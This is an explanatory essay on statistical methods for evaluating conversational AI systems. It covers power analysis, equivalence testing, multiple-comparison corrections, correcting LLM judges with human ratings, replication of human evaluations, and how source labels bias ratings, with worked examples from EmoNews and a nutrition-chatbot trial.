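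A researcher can use simulation to estimate the power of a study in which the same few raters judge many conversations, a design for which no simple formula exists. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. The researcher writes a program that generates thousands of datasets of invented ratings, with an assumed difference between the systems and assumed variation between raters and texts, and runs the planned test on each. The estimated power is the share of datasets in which the test finds a significant difference in the assumed direction.

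### Power calculated after the study

After a non-significant result, some researchers calculate observed power, which is the power their test would have if the true difference equaled the one they observed. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 journals that recommended calculating power after the experiment, and two of those journals had a policy of asking authors for it.

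Observed power adds no information beyond the p-value, which already determines it. For a one-sided test of a normally distributed average with a known standard deviation, p = .05 corresponds to an observed power of 50%, and any higher p-value corresponds to a lower observed power. Observed power is about 41% for the engagement result in EmoNews and about 10% for the item labeled RAG evaluation (d = .301), both low because the results were non-significant.

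Reading observed power as evidence also leads to a contradiction. A null result is usually considered more convincing when power was high, because the study would probably have found a real difference. By that argument, EmoNews has better evidence of no difference in engagement, where observed power was higher, than on the RAG item. But the p-values were .090 for engagement and .580 for the RAG item, so the data fit "no difference" much less well for engagement.

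Researchers sometimes calculate power for a difference that would matter, instead of the observed difference. This is the right calculation before a study, but afterwards a confidence interval is more informative. In an example from Hoenig and Heisey, the observed average is 2 and the 95% interval runs from −.01 to 4.01. The interval includes 4, so the data do not rule out a true value of 4. A researcher who looked only at power might wrongly conclude that 4 is too high, because the result was non-significant and the power to detect a true value of 4 was about 97%.

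Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) defends some uses of observed effects in power calculations, but agrees that observed power for a single test is often uninformative.

### Whether task performance suffered in EmoNews

The claim that EmoNews improved conversations "without compromising task performance" is based on three non-significant results. A study this small would usually miss a moderate loss, so these results alone cannot support the claim.

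The confidence intervals show how large a loss would be consistent with the data. For the RAG item, d is .301 with a standard error of .45, so the 95% interval runs from about −.58 to 1.18. The published d values are unsigned, so the table gives the largest loss in the interval, in standard deviations, for each possible direction of the effect.

| Item | If the new system scored higher | If the new system scored lower |
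|---|---|---|
| RAG evaluation | .58 | 1.18 |
| Task achievement 1 | .67 | 1.08 |
| Task achievement 2 | .81 | .95 |

For all three items, the data are therefore compatible with a loss of more than half a standard deviation. If ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the data would be compatible with users rating the new system's replies 0.8 points less consistent on a five-point item.

The claim may still be true, but the design of the systems supports it better than the ratings do. Since only the voice differs, the content of the replies should be about equally good, and the preliminary tests suggest that the new voice was about as easy to understand. Matsuura and colleagues could have made this argument and added that they had too few ratings to check it. In their discussion section, they are more careful than in their conclusion and say only that they observed no significant differences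 on these items.

This mistake is common outside AI research too. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them had based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

A study can show that any difference between two systems is too small to matter, though it can't show that they are exactly equal. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the true difference is at least as large as this margin, so a significant result is evidence that the difference is smaller than the margin.

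The standard method is called "two one-sided tests", or TOST:

lower test: t = (difference + margin) / standard error

upper test: t = (difference − margin) / standard error

The lower test checks whether the difference is clearly above −margin, and the upper test checks whether it is clearly below +margin. Both must be significant at .05, which happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −margin and +margin. The interval is 90%, not 95%, because each test allows a 5% error on one side.

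Combined with an ordinary test, an equivalence test can show that a difference is significant, equivalent to zero, both or neither. With a very large sample, a difference can be both clearly above zero and too small to matter. Lakens calls the result "undetermined" when it is neither significant nor equivalent. With a margin of half a standard deviation, all three task items in EmoNews are undetermined.

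Ten conversations per system could not have shown equivalence within that margin. Even if the two averages had been identical, the 90% interval would have extended .78 observed standard deviations in each direction. According to Lakens, 80% power requires 28 observations per group for a margin of .8 standard deviations, 70 for .5 and 429 for .2, assuming no true difference. If the systems differ slightly, the test requires more observations.

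A non-inferiority test needs fewer conversations and fits the EmoNews claim better. "Without compromising" rules out a loss but allows a gain, so only the lower test matters. For a margin of .5, this takes about 51 conversations per system. On the published figures, the RAG item would barely pass, and only if the new system had the higher average. The other two items would fail either way. A margin chosen after seeing the data would not be convincing anyway, because a researcher can always pick one wide enough to pass.

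*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) includes a successful equivalence test of a small model against GPT-4o mini, using five-point ratings and a margin of 0.25 points. The average difference was 0.115 points with a standard error of 0.069, so the 90% interval ran from about 0.00 to 0.23 and lay inside the margin. The ratings had a standard deviation of 0.88, so a standard error that small would require about 325 independent ratings of each system.

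Published claims of equivalence rarely go through these steps. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a language model compressed to take up less memory performs as well as the original, and found that none stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh also shows that models with similar average scores can differ on many individual questions. Two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.6 percentage points of each other on 1,000 math questions, but on about 18% of the questions only one of them was right.

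The required sample sizes in Singh's tables are probably too low. For one benchmark with a margin of 2 points, they list 2,164 questions for 80% power, but Singh's formula accounts for the chance that only one of the two tests fails. By Lakens's formula, 2,164 questions give 60% power, and 80% power requires about 3,000.

### No failures in twenty conversations

Averages are a poor guide to rare but serious failures, such as an assistant inventing a news story. A team may instead report that it saw no such failure in 20 conversations. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing none in 20 independent conversations is (1 − q)²⁰. This falls to 5% when q is about 14%, so a system that fails in one conversation out of seven could still plausibly show no failures in 20.

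For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives nearly the same limit. With no failures in 100 conversations, the rate could still be 3%. To rule out a rate of 1% or more, a team needs 299 conversations without a failure. These figures assume the conversations are independent, so 20 conversations that all start from the same prompt provide less assurance than 20 independent ones.

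Differences in failure rates are even harder to detect. If the baseline fails in four of ten conversations and the new system in none, Fisher's exact test, the usual test for small counts, gives p = .09. The baseline would have to fail in five of ten for the difference to be significant.

Teams worried about a particular failure can choose test cases that tend to trigger it, such as news topics on which the assistant is likely to make things up. This reveals more failures per conversation, but the measured failure rate no longer reflects ordinary use.

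### Several outcomes in one study

Every additional test is another chance of a false positive. If there are no true differences, six independent tests at a threshold of .05 have a 26% chance (1 − .95⁶) of producing at least one significant result. EmoNews tested six outcomes without correcting for multiple tests. Its outcomes were probably correlated, since someone who enjoys a conversation may rate everything higher, and correlation would usually bring the risk below 26%.

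The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives .05/6 = .0083 for six tests. This keeps the risk of any false positive at or below 5%, however the outcomes are related. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer significant results. The researcher sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the lowest with .05/6, the next with .05/5, then .05/4 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The table applies both methods to six invented p-values.

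| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Significant with |
|---|---|---|---|
| .004 | .0083 | .0083 | both |
| .009 | .0083 | .0100 | Holm only |
| .012 | .0083 | .0125 | Holm only |
| .030 | .0083 | .0167 | neither |
| .200 | .0083 | .0250 | neither |
| .600 | .0083 | .0500 | neither |

A correction would not have changed the results in EmoNews, because the emotion item (p < .001) is significant even with the correction and nothing else was significant without it. But it would have made the study even less sensitive. With ten conversations per system and a true d of .8, lowering the threshold from .05 to .0083 reduces the power from 40% to roughly 15%. Reaching 80% power would take about 40 conversations per system, instead of 26 without the correction.

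A small study can avoid this problem by naming one primary outcome before collecting data. The team tests that outcome at .05 and treats the rest as exploratory. The disadvantage is that the team can't change its choice later. If Matsuura and colleagues had named engagement, their main result would have been non-significant, and if they had named the emotion item, the paper would mainly have confirmed that listeners notice an emotional voice. The team should publish its choice with a date so that readers can check it was made before the results were seen. For most studies with ten or twenty conversations, one primary outcome is better than correcting across six.

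To claim that a system is no worse on any of three items, all three non-inferiority tests have to pass. No correction for multiple comparisons is necessary, because extra tests don't make a false claim easier to establish. However, they reduce the chance of establishing a true one. If each of three independent tests has 80% power, all three pass only 51% of the time.

The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of systems, so that eight systems form 28 pairs. Arawjo ran eight prompts for a small language model on 120 customer-support messages with known categories, then repeatedly drew 20 of the messages to imitate a small evaluation. The prompt with the highest score on 20 messages was an inferior one 43% of the time. After a correction for all 28 comparisons, 20 messages were enough to rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of the draws, but 80 messages were enough in 97%.

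### Research on power since 2020

Card and colleagues made low power a prominent topic in language research in 2020. They examined 97 experiments with human evaluation from one large 2019 conference, and only 24% reported any significance test. They found only one power analysis in all the papers they surveyed, and it gave too little detail to tell how it was done.

They then simulated typical studies, using several large sets of ratings to estimate how much raters and texts vary. The most common design had three raters and 100 texts. At the higher of two realistic levels of variation, it had adequate power only for differences of at least 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale, or 0.8 points on a five-point item. The simulations assumed that every rater judged every text, so this design had only three raters in total. Adding texts does little to average out three people's preferences, which helps explain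 why 100 texts were not enough to detect smaller differences.

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, argued that the usual analysis reduces power further. They simulated ratings with 50, 100 or 500 texts per system and analyzed them with both a linear mixed-effects model, which treats the steps between ratings as equal, and an ordinal one. The ordinal model with 50 texts had about as much power as the linear model with 100.

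This advantage is much larger than the earlier comparisons of rank tests and t-tests would suggest. Howcroft and Rieser generated their data from an ordinal model, which favored the ordinal analysis because its assumptions were true by construction. They also adjusted the linear model's p-values for the limited number of raters, while their software for the ordinal model makes no such adjustment, and this may have added to the advantage. An ordinal model is a reasonable choice for ordinal ratings, but this result is not a good reason to halve a planned sample.

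They also recommend recruiting more participants and reducing noise. When they repeated an earlier rating study with more detailed instructions, the raters agreed more closely. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, gave raters of news summaries a narrower task. They broke each reference summary into single facts and asked people only whether each fact appeared in the system's summary. Krippendorff's alpha was about .75, compared with .49 and .66 in two earlier collections.

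Even so, similar systems were hard to tell apart. When two systems' scores on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap, differed by one to two points, power was about .20 with 100 texts and about .50 with 500.

### Correcting a model judge with human ratings

A language model can rate a thousand conversations for little money, but its ratings may be biased. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in the journal *Science*, uses a small number of human ratings to remove that bias. The model judge scores every conversation, and people rate a random subset:

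corrected average = judge's average over all conversations + average of (human rating − judge's score) in the subset

If the judge averages 4.0 over 1,000 conversations, but on a random 50 of them it averages 3.9 and people average 3.4, then it scores 0.5 points too high and the corrected average is 3.5. This correction works without knowing why the judge scores too high. The subset must be random, because the error on hand-picked conversations may differ from the error on the rest.

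If the judge follows people's ratings closely, the gap between them varies little from one conversation to the next, and a few human ratings are enough to estimate it precisely. With a poor judge, the gap can vary more than the human ratings do, in which case the correction makes the estimate worse. A newer version of the method therefore multiplies the judge's scores by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data, so that a useless judge has almost no effect on the estimate.

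Arawjo extended the method to nine common tests, including the Mann-Whitney and signed-rank tests. In simulations with many kinds of biased judges and no true difference between systems, the corrected tests produced false positives about 5% of the time, as intended.

### Why high agreement does not make a judge safe

Many researchers skip the correction. They show that the judge agrees well with people on a sample, then run ordinary tests on the judge's scores alone. Arawjo's simulations show that this can produce many false positives. For five-point ratings, the risk of a false positive was highest when the agreement coefficient was between .80 and .90, a level that researchers often call "almost perfect", and returned to normal only above .99. For pass-or-fail judgments, higher agreement reduced the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at a Cohen's kappa of .81.

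The likely reason is that agreement coefficients mostly reflect random error, while false conclusions come from bias toward one system. Suppose two systems are equally good, but the judge scores long replies higher, which raises the wordier system's scores by 0.2 standard deviations. This hardly lowers the judge's agreement with people. But with 500 conversations per system, an ordinary test finds a significant difference nearly 90% of the time. A noisier judge would agree less with people, and its noise would partly hide the bias. More scores from the judge make the problem worse, because the test then detects the bias more reliably.

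A judge's bias can also hide a real improvement. Arawjo constructed data in which new instructions improved an AI system's written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter, and the judge preferred longer feedback. The judge's scores for 60 cases showed a difference of −0.08 points, although its agreement with people was .83. Correcting the scores with 15 human ratings per version gave a difference of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

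### How many human ratings a judge can replace

The value of a judge depends on ρ, the correlation between its scores and human ratings. If people rate n of N conversations, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from this many human ratings:

effective number = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

With 30 human ratings, 1,000 scored conversations and a ρ² of .4, the effective sample size is 49. In Arawjo's simulations, the average gain at that ρ² was slightly smaller, at 1.57 times the number of human ratings, and at a ρ² of .6 it was about 2.3 times. When ρ² was below .2, the judge was not worth using. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings per system, and the evalstats package reports no corrected results for fewer than 15. Researchers should also adjust the judge's instructions on separate data, because a judge tuned on the human-rated subset will look more accurate there than it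 is elsewhere.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the calculation around to plan a study. The researcher starts with the number of human ratings that an ordinary power calculation requires, n*, and solves for the number that is enough when a judge scores N conversations:

n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − ρ²))

If n* is 200 and ρ² is .70, people need to rate only 65 conversations when the judge scores 2,000. More scoring by the judge soon stops helping, because n cannot fall below n* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. In the common case of detecting a d of .5, n* is 64 per system. If ρ² is .4 and the judge scores 640 conversations per system, 40 human ratings per system would be enough.

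These savings depend on knowing ρ² in advance, and Kim warns that a pilot study can overestimate it. If a pilot of 20 conversations finds a ρ² of .40, the 95% interval is about .07 to .71. At the lower end, the study would need 60 human ratings per system instead of 40. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

Disagreement between human raters also limits the gain. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had a single-rater intraclass correlation of about .27. A judge that perfectly predicted the quality they agreed on would have a ρ² of about .27 with one psychiatrist's ratings, which is below the .4 that Arawjo recommends. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings would raise the limit to about .53. Kim's method treats human ratings as the standard and does not correct for unreliable raters.

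For a study like EmoNews, the larger obstacle is that someone still has to talk to the system before a judge can score the conversation, and that person can fill in a questionnaire in another minute or two. The method is most useful when many conversations already exist, for example in the logs of a public chatbot, and each expert rating is expensive.

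## Whether results hold for other raters, other conversations and real use

A p-value applies only to the population that a study sampled. If a team recruits random customers of a news service and lets them ask about whatever interests them, a significant result is evidence about that service's customers. The same p-value from three developers talking to their own system about topics they picked is evidence only about those developers and topics.

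Matsuura and colleagues collected the EmoNews sample "by conducting 10 dialogues with each system". They may have held the conversations themselves, and they don't say who chose the topics. Developers know which questions their system handles well and which emotions it is supposed to express, so even their honest ratings can differ from a stranger's.

If researchers assign conversations to systems at random, an exact permutation test is valid for the people and topics in the study, even if they are a convenience sample. The test requires no assumption about a wider population. A low p-value is evidence that the choice of system affected at least some of these conversations. Whether it would affect other people's conversations is a matter of judgment. Matsuura and colleagues do not mention random assignment.

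### Other raters, topics, runs and versions

A system's advantage can vary from person to person and from topic to topic. If the same people discuss the same topics with both systems, the uncertainty in the average difference is approximately:

variance of the difference = rater variance / raters + topic variance / topics + 2 × remaining variance / conversations per system

The first two variances describe how much the advantage varies. A mixed-effects model estimates them with random slopes. Suppose the advantage has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across people and 0.5 across topics, and the remaining standard deviation is 1 point. The table shows the standard error for a study with two raters and five topics.

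| Conversations per system | For these raters and topics only | For raters and topics in general |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | .45 | .61 |
| 100 | .14 | .44 |
| 1,000 | .04 | .42 |

With 1,000 conversations, the researchers would know almost exactly how much these two people prefer the new system on these five topics, but little more about everyone else than they did with 100. Spreading 100 conversations over ten people and ten topics would reduce the general standard error to .26.

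Psychologists call using several topics or scenarios "stimulus sampling". Stanford Graduate School of Business (2022) describes experiments that gave an AI agent different jobs, such as working as a security guard or handling customer complaints, to check that people's reactions did not depend on one scenario. Topics could matter a lot for EmoNews, because a sad voice may suit a report on an earthquake but sound out of place in one on interest rates.

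New raters are a useful check only if they don't share the old raters' biases. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared two AI judges from different companies, Haiku and Flash-Lite, with human votes on 23 pairs of systems for which the votes gave a significant winner. Each judge picked that winner 22 times, and both were wrong about the same pair, so checking one judge against the other would not have exposed the mistake. Two groups of human raters from the same laboratory could also share a bias.

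Results can also change when the same system runs again, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Live conversations include this variation because each one is a new run, but a study that saves one reply per question and shows it to many raters leaves it out. If a chatbot invents a fact in one out of ten replies to a question, the saved reply probably won't contain the error, no matter how many raters read it.

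A study can't sample future versions of a system, so its p-value doesn't cover them. The only direct evidence about them comes from repeating the study. EmoNews is relatively easy to rerun because Matsuura and colleagues published their code and used models that anyone can download. Companies can withdraw commercial models, however. In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) repeated an experiment that had used GPT-4, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash because OpenAI no longer offered the original model. The result was similar, but the experiment tested how people react to being told that an AI wrote something, which probably depends less on the model than a comparison between two chatbots does.

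### Attempts to repeat published evaluations

In the ReproHum project, laboratories repeat published human evaluations of language systems. Its organizers also run ReproNLP, a series of shared tasks in which research groups repeat evaluations and compare the results. The first obstacle was finding repeatable studies. For *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) searched papers from two leading venues and contacted the researchers.

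| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search results, 2018 to 2022 | 177 |
| Suitable and affordable to repeat | 116 |
| Researchers replied | 45 |
| Researchers could supply enough information to continue | 20 |
| All necessary details known for at least one experiment | 15 |

Published information alone was enough to repeat the study in fewer than 5% of the 116 suitable papers. With the researchers' help, the share rose to only 13% (15 of 116). When researchers couldn't help, it was usually because the person involved had moved on, often from a graduate position, and nobody had kept the files. Most of the original results therefore can't be checked by repeating the study, though this doesn't show that they were wrong.

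Belz and colleagues then chose six experiments and found flaws in five. A later paper from the project, *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, reports flaws in every experiment selected. Some researchers had loaded the wrong system's outputs, excluded participants without a rule set in advance, or reported incorrect numbers.

Because of these flaws, Belz and colleagues now standardize and correct each experiment, have it run twice, and compare the two new results with each other. This tests whether careful evaluations agree, but no longer whether the original findings were correct.

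Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser repeated one study for the project (*ReproHum #0927-03*) and could not reproduce a result about the fluency of generated text. They had limited information about the original study and no access to its participant pool. Their participants were more inclined to prefer one system's response, so the two groups may have used the response options differently.

Results from small studies can also differ when nobody has made a mistake. With ten conversations per system and a true d of .8, power is 40%, so if the same study is run twice, only one of the two results will be significant 48% of the time (2 × .4 × .6). But the two runs will rank the systems in the same order about 93% of the time. If the true d is .3, the rankings will match only 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the systems were equally good.

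For the engagement result in EmoNews, the standard error of the difference between the original d and the d from a repeat of the same size is about √2 × .47 = .66. A repeat could therefore produce a d anywhere from about −.5 to 2.1 and still be consistent with the original.

### A nutrition chatbot in seven weeks of use

People can like a chatbot's messages without benefiting from them. Of the 28 experiments that Belz and colleagues examined in detail, 26 asked people for subjective judgments of the output, and only two measured its effect on an outside task. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) reports both judgments and effects for a chatbot that helps people keep to a diet.

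The basic chatbot uses stock phrases to report on the calories and nutrients in a user's food diary. Li and colleagues added two features based on Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters. One rephrases the stock messages, and the other offers counseling on problems such as stress eating. Before the trial, 20 crowd workers compared 11 stock messages with rephrased versions. On average, 65% preferred the rephrased version and about 72% found it more natural.

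Li and colleagues then randomly assigned people to three versions of the chatbot. Of the 87 people who started, 81 completed the seven weeks: 26 with the basic chatbot, 27 with rephrasing, and 28 with rephrasing and counseling. The researchers measured people's positive and negative emotions, three aspects of how much they used the chatbot, and how far they were from their goals for calories and five nutrients.

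Comparing three pairs of groups on 11 outcomes gave 33 tests. Two were significant, both with p = .02. If neither feature had any effect, 33 tests would still produce 1.65 false positives on average. Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that there was no consistent benefit.

The two significant results are also hard to attribute to the features. People with counseling moved closer to their carbohydrate goals than people with rephrasing alone, but neither group differed significantly from the basic group. People with counseling also used the chatbot on more days than the basic group, but the chatbot sent them a counseling offer every Friday, and this reminder may explain the difference.

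However, the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. A simple comparison of two groups of 27 has 80% power to detect a true d of about .78, but only about 44% power to detect one of .5. Weekly measurements may have raised the power somewhat. For calories, the published difference and p-value imply that the full chatbot's effect over the trial, compared with the basic one, had a 95% interval from a benefit of about 7 percentage points to a loss of about 3. The full group started 27% away from its calorie goals, so a 7-point gain would be worthwhile.

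Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that these models are "unable to effectively promote dietary adherence". They discuss several other limitations, but not the number of participants. They chose seven weeks because of funding, and no earlier trial had shown how long an effect should take. Their hardware limited them to a small model. They replaced the counseling model with a retrained version before the fifth week, and the chatbot lost access to the food diaries for several days.

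The trial was closer to real use than a rating task, but participants received weekly vouchers and were told to use the chatbot at least five times a week. People without the vouchers or instructions might have stopped sooner, or differed more in which version they kept using.

### How labels and expectations change ratings

Blinding means keeping people from knowing which condition they are in, so that their expectations can't influence the results. The evidence that expectations affect ratings of AI is strong. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 participants, in which an AI wrote replies about people's emotional experiences. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when the researchers said that a human had written them.

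Zhao repeated part of this work. In the original experiment, with 725 participants, the label had an effect of d = .34. Zhao planned for a smaller effect of .30 in case the published value was too high, and recruited 348 people. After exclusions, 272 remained and d was .47, with an interval from about .23 to .71. That interval includes .34, so the larger estimate is compatible with the original.

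Dolan (2026) describes similar findings about therapy in the news article *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine*. The article covers "Perceived Authorship and Conversational Evaluations", a study by Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain in which 84 graduate students of clinical psychology rated three transcripts from human therapists and three from a customized ChatGPT. The students rated the AI transcripts higher when they did not know the source. When the researchers swapped the labels, the students preferred the AI transcripts they believed were human, and when the researchers revealed the true sources, they preferred the human ones. The three phases came in a fixed order, so familiarity with the transcripts could have contributed to the changes in ratings.

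Dolan gives no effect sizes, but an earlier study from the same group does. In *Revealing the source* (Jain, Pareek and Carlbring, 2024), 140 people rated replies from ChatGPT and from human professionals without knowing which was which. Six months later, 111 of them rated the replies again with the sources revealed. Ratings of the human replies rose by a d of .42 to .57, while ratings of the AI replies barely changed. Everyone learned the sources, so the study can't separate the effect of the labels from any effect of the six-month gap.

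A better design varies the true source and the stated source independently. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* did this with replies from doctors and a chatbot. The chatbot's replies got higher empathy ratings than the doctors' under either label, and labeling a reply as a doctor's raised its rating regardless of who wrote it. Both effects were large. A study that compared correctly labeled replies would have mixed the two effects, and the label could have hidden the chatbot's advantage.

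Labels affect judgments of speech too. In *Perceptions of Therapists Identified as AI Generated or Human*, Blake, Berman and Solomon played 300 people two recordings with the same content, both by human therapists. Listeners rated the therapist labeled as AI lower on empathy, credibility and the expected success of treatment.

Removing labels does not always blind raters, because they may recognize the source. In *A quantitative comparison of AI and human therapists during simulated therapy*, raters with experience of therapy could reliably detect the AI therapist from unlabeled transcripts and disliked it, while less experienced raters could not reliably detect it.

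Raters' guesses about who wrote a response may affect their ratings even when the guesses are wrong. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, clinicians guessed the source of psychological advice at about chance level, yet they rated advice higher when they believed it came from an expert. This is weaker evidence than an experiment with assigned labels would give, because clinicians may have guessed "expert" when they already liked the advice.

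### Why hiding the emotion labels did not blind EmoNews

Keeping the emotion labels off the screen was sensible, since someone who reads "sad" may be more likely to hear sadness in the voice. But raters could still tell the two systems apart by voice, because only one of them changes its tone. Anyone who knew the purpose of the study could tell which system the researchers hoped would score higher.

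The experiments on labels compared humans with AI, so they don't show how much higher people would rate a new system because they expect it to be better. An effect similar in size to those in the label experiments, around .3 to .6 standard deviations, would account for much of the .82 difference in engagement. If the raters were the developers, they also had a personal interest in the outcome.

Researchers can hide the hypothesis even when participants have to hear the difference being tested. They can recruit people who don't know what the study is about and have each person use only one system, so that nobody can compare the two voices. Afterwards, they can ask participants what they thought the study was testing.

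A baseline with the same expressive voice but randomly chosen emotions would also help, because both systems would sound emotional but only one would match the news. Listeners could then no longer identify the new system by its expressive voice alone, though they could still notice a mismatch, such as a cheerful report of an earthquake. This comparison would also separate the value of suitable emotion from that of a livelier voice.

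### What small studies are good for

A small study can be a good way to find faults. A fault that affects one conversation in five has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten independent conversations. One example proves that the fault exists, and the testers don't have to be typical users. They can even be the developers, though outsiders will try things that developers would not. But such a test can't measure how common the fault is in normal use.

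The testers also have to notice the fault. In the crowd workers' comparison of nutrition messages, one rephrased message told the user they had reached 40% of their protein goal, when the stock message said 60%. Only four of the 20 workers reported the discrepancy. Most workers preferred the rephrased message (70%) and found it more natural (85%), so the error would not have shown in the average ratings. If each person has a one-in-five chance of reporting such an error, three testers will all miss it about half the time, and ten will all miss it 11% of the time.

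Written comments can show which complaints a developer could fix. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one participant found the chatbot's imitation of empathy annoying, while another was annoyed that it was a chatbot. Rewriting the replies might satisfy the first person but probably not the second.

Small samples are also suitable for checking whether people notice a feature, because such effects are often very large. The emotion item in EmoNews is one such check, and these checks are sound as long as nobody treats them as evidence of a benefit. A stricter version would play 20 clips to listeners and ask which of the five emotions each one expresses. Random guessing would give four correct answers on average, and eight or more only 3% of the time. Listeners who want to please the researchers would find it harder to do so, because they wouldn't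 know the right answers.

A pilot study can help plan a larger one by estimating how much ratings vary, but this estimate is rough too. With ten pilot conversations per system, the 95% interval for the pooled standard deviation runs from about 0.76 to 1.48 times the estimate. The required sample depends on the square of the standard deviation, so a study planned with 64 conversations per system could need from 37 to 140. Adding 40% to the planned sample, for about 90 conversations per system, gives an 80% chance that it is large enough. These figures assume normally distributed ratings and a pilot with the same kinds of raters and topics as the main study.

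Finally, a pilot tests the procedure. Zhao discovered after collecting the data that the AI had sometimes misunderstood participants. One person wrote that their emotional experience was asking about natal charts, and the AI explained what natal charts are. Zhao removed eight people for this reason and disclosed that the original plan had not included this exclusion. A pilot might have revealed the problem in time to write a rule for it. Researchers who use a pilot to change the system, the questionnaire or the exclusion rules should then test the final version on new conversations.
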